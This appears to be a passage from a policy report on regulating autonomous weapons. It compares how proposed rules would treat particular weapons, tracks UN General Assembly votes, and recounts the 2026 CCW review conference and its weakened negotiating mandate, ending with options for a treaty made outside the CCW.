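| Weapon | O'Connell's rule (2014) | Campaigners' treaty | ICRC proposal | Expert group's elements | US directive |
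|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Banned | Banned | Banned | Restricted | Permitted |
| Phalanx on a warship | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Harpy | Banned | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Bumblebee | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Restricted |
| Drone that searches for people | Banned | Banned | Banned | Restricted | Restricted |

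All five would allow Phalanx under conditions, though O'Connell's limits on location would rule out some uses that the others allow.

The texts treat mines differently, partly because their definitions differ. The US directive excludes mines, although the 1996 protocol on mines still binds the United States. The expert group's elements restrict a mine only if its pressure-sensitive fuse can be said to "identify" and "select" a target, which many governments would dispute. If it can, the clause on anticipating effects would rule out an unmarked minefield near a village.

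Only O'Connell would ban Harpy, because of the time it spends waiting. The other texts would not require a person to choose the particular radar if the crew limits the search and knows what else might match the target profile. The US directive would require senior approval, because no operator supervises the weapon during its search.

The Bumblebee row is unusual because the American text is the strictest. Bumblebee is not an autonomous weapon, but the US directive also sets design and testing requirements for semi-autonomous weapons. Its first version, issued in 2012, prohibited such weapons on drones from choosing a new target after losing contact with their operator. This rule is sensible for any army whose enemy jams radio links, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could leave it out.

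The most important disagreement is over the drone that searches for people. O'Connell would ban it because no human chooses the victim, while the campaigners and the ICRC would ban it because its sensors pick out people. The expert group's elements would allow it if its users could anticipate and limit its effects and comply with the rest of the law. A state could argue that an attack on an isolated trench would meet these conditions, but opponents would answer that the drone cannot recognise a wounded soldier.

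The US directive would require senior approval and realistic tests for the same drone. Ukraine's rules are stricter on this point. They require a human to make the final decision to strike, according to the developer of the drones used near Bakhmut.

The texts would also apply differently to the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia. If the software was aiming at propane tanks, the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature would have forbidden the attack outright. Under the elements, investigators would have to establish whether the tanks contributed to military action at the time and what civilian harm the attackers expected.

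### Votes in New York

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have supported action on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The figures below come from its First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament before the full Assembly votes.

| Year | Votes in favour | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views |
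| 2024 | 161 | Called consultations in New York for 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | Urged CCW members to complete the elements |
| 2026 | 163 | Called on states to negotiate an instrument |

Five states voted against and eight abstained in 2023. Three voted against and 13 abstained in 2024, and in 2025 the numbers were again five and eight. Totals in the full Assembly differ somewhat because other delegations are present. The Assembly adopted the 2023 resolution by 152 votes to 4 and the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3.

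Russia voted no in each of the first three years. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025, when the UN General Assembly asked CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The American shift matters more than the small changes in the vote total because it added a leading military power to the opposition just as the resolutions moved from consultation towards a treaty.

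The Assembly's resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a state that votes for one has not promised to join a ban. A state could have voted for the 2023 text simply because it wanted a report. The call for negotiations in 2026 is better evidence of what governments want, and 163 of them supported it, according to an ICRC statement quoted by A News.

Support also grew within the CCW. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, the number had passed 70. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, but Brazil's statement is public and names the states.

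### The week in Geneva

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, gives their deadline as one year. About a dozen states supported that timetable, while a clear majority supported a slower proposal for a binding protocol by 2028.

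These numbers come from Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the most detailed public account of the week. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which favours stronger international law, and some of the details come from delegates talking in the corridors.

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the 2028 proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have repeated the expert group's old task. Under another disputed sentence, the protocol would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

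On Friday, supporters of a treaty began to make concessions. A proposed "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. By around two on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and it left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone ninety minutes later. The conference ended just before five in the morning with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

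### Who blocked the mandate

Press accounts differ on which states to blame. The Guardian's report focuses on Russian objections. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States but describes specific objections from only Russia on the final night.

Russia's statement in September fits this account. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia wanted the expert group to have a new mandate, but as "a forum for discussions", and said that taking the subject to any other forum would be counterproductive. Løvold reports that the head of Russia's delegation said in November that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

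The United States holds that existing law and national procedures are enough. The 2018 paper gives that reasoning, and the vote against the 2025 resolution is consistent with it. The Washington Post's report on September supports the charge that the United States weakened the elements. It is less clear how far the United States would have gone in November, because under a consensus rule a state can stay quiet while another objects. Russia did the visible blocking on the last night, but there is no good evidence that the United States would have accepted a binding mandate if Russia had given way.

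Other governments took positions in between. China said in September that it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. Britain wanted to build on the elements and preserve the consensus behind them. Türkiye opposed using the elements as a step towards any binding instrument. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle none of the remaining disputes.

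### What the new mandate allows

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the opportunity to begin negotiations at once.

The mandate goes further than the previous one because the group must now produce the instrument itself, not only elements for one. A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument could still lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention as a binding treaty in 2024. But that resolution specified a convention from the start, while the November mandate leaves the decision on whether to make a treaty until the end.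 Any state can block the result.

Even an agreed protocol would take time to become law. CCW members would have to adopt it by consensus, and it would enter into force six months after 20 states accepted it. The members have not restricted another weapon since the mine protocol of 1996, though in 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing explosives after wars. They would have negotiated a treaty in 2027 on the ICRC's timetable, but under the November mandate they may still be deciding at the end of 2028 whether they want one.

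### A treaty made elsewhere

The CCW offers a way around part of the deadlock. Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority (at least 65 states) agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to every state. Human Rights Watch counted 70 members in favour of negotiations in September, so there may already be enough votes.

It is less certain that supporters could adopt the finished protocol over Russia's objection. Article 8 says that the conference adopts a protocol "in the same manner" as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it still has a veto at that stage. No state could block the start of negotiations, but supporters might have to adopt the final text in another forum.

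The General Assembly could also open negotiations by a vote. In 2013, it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that required consensus. A group of like-minded governments could instead negotiate on their own, as such groups did for mines and cluster munitions. Summits on responsible military AI are another forum, but they produce political declarations, not treaties. The third summit was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

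A treaty made outside the CCW could contain the clauses that the expert group dropped or never accepted. It could ban weapons that target people, restrict the others to targets that are military objectives by nature, and forbid members from making or transferring unlawful designs. It could also cover police forces, which the CCW's rules for armed conflict generally do not. It could set up the reporting and inspection that the elements lack, even if inspecting software remained difficult.

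Under the Vienna Convention, such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, so Russian, American and Israeli forces could continue as before. If many states joined, the treaty might slowly help to create a customary rule, but states that objected from the beginning could argue that the rule did not apply to them. The treaty would also do little to reassure a member that borders Russia. After the withdrawals from the mine ban, negotiators could not assume that such a member would stay.

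Members that fight alongside the United States would need rules for joint operations. The cluster munitions treaty lets its members take part in operations with states that have not joined, if they do not use the banned weapons or expressly ask for their use. A similar clause would make it easier for NATO countries to join, but it would also let them benefit from attacks that their own forces could not carry out.

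The treaty could still affect non-members' weapons through trade. Members could stop their companies from supplying target-recognition software or complete guidance modules to armies that use banned weapons. They would have much less control over ordinary components. The Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia is the kind of part that developers also buy for civilian robots, and an export ban strict enough to keep it out of every drone would also stop much harmless trade.
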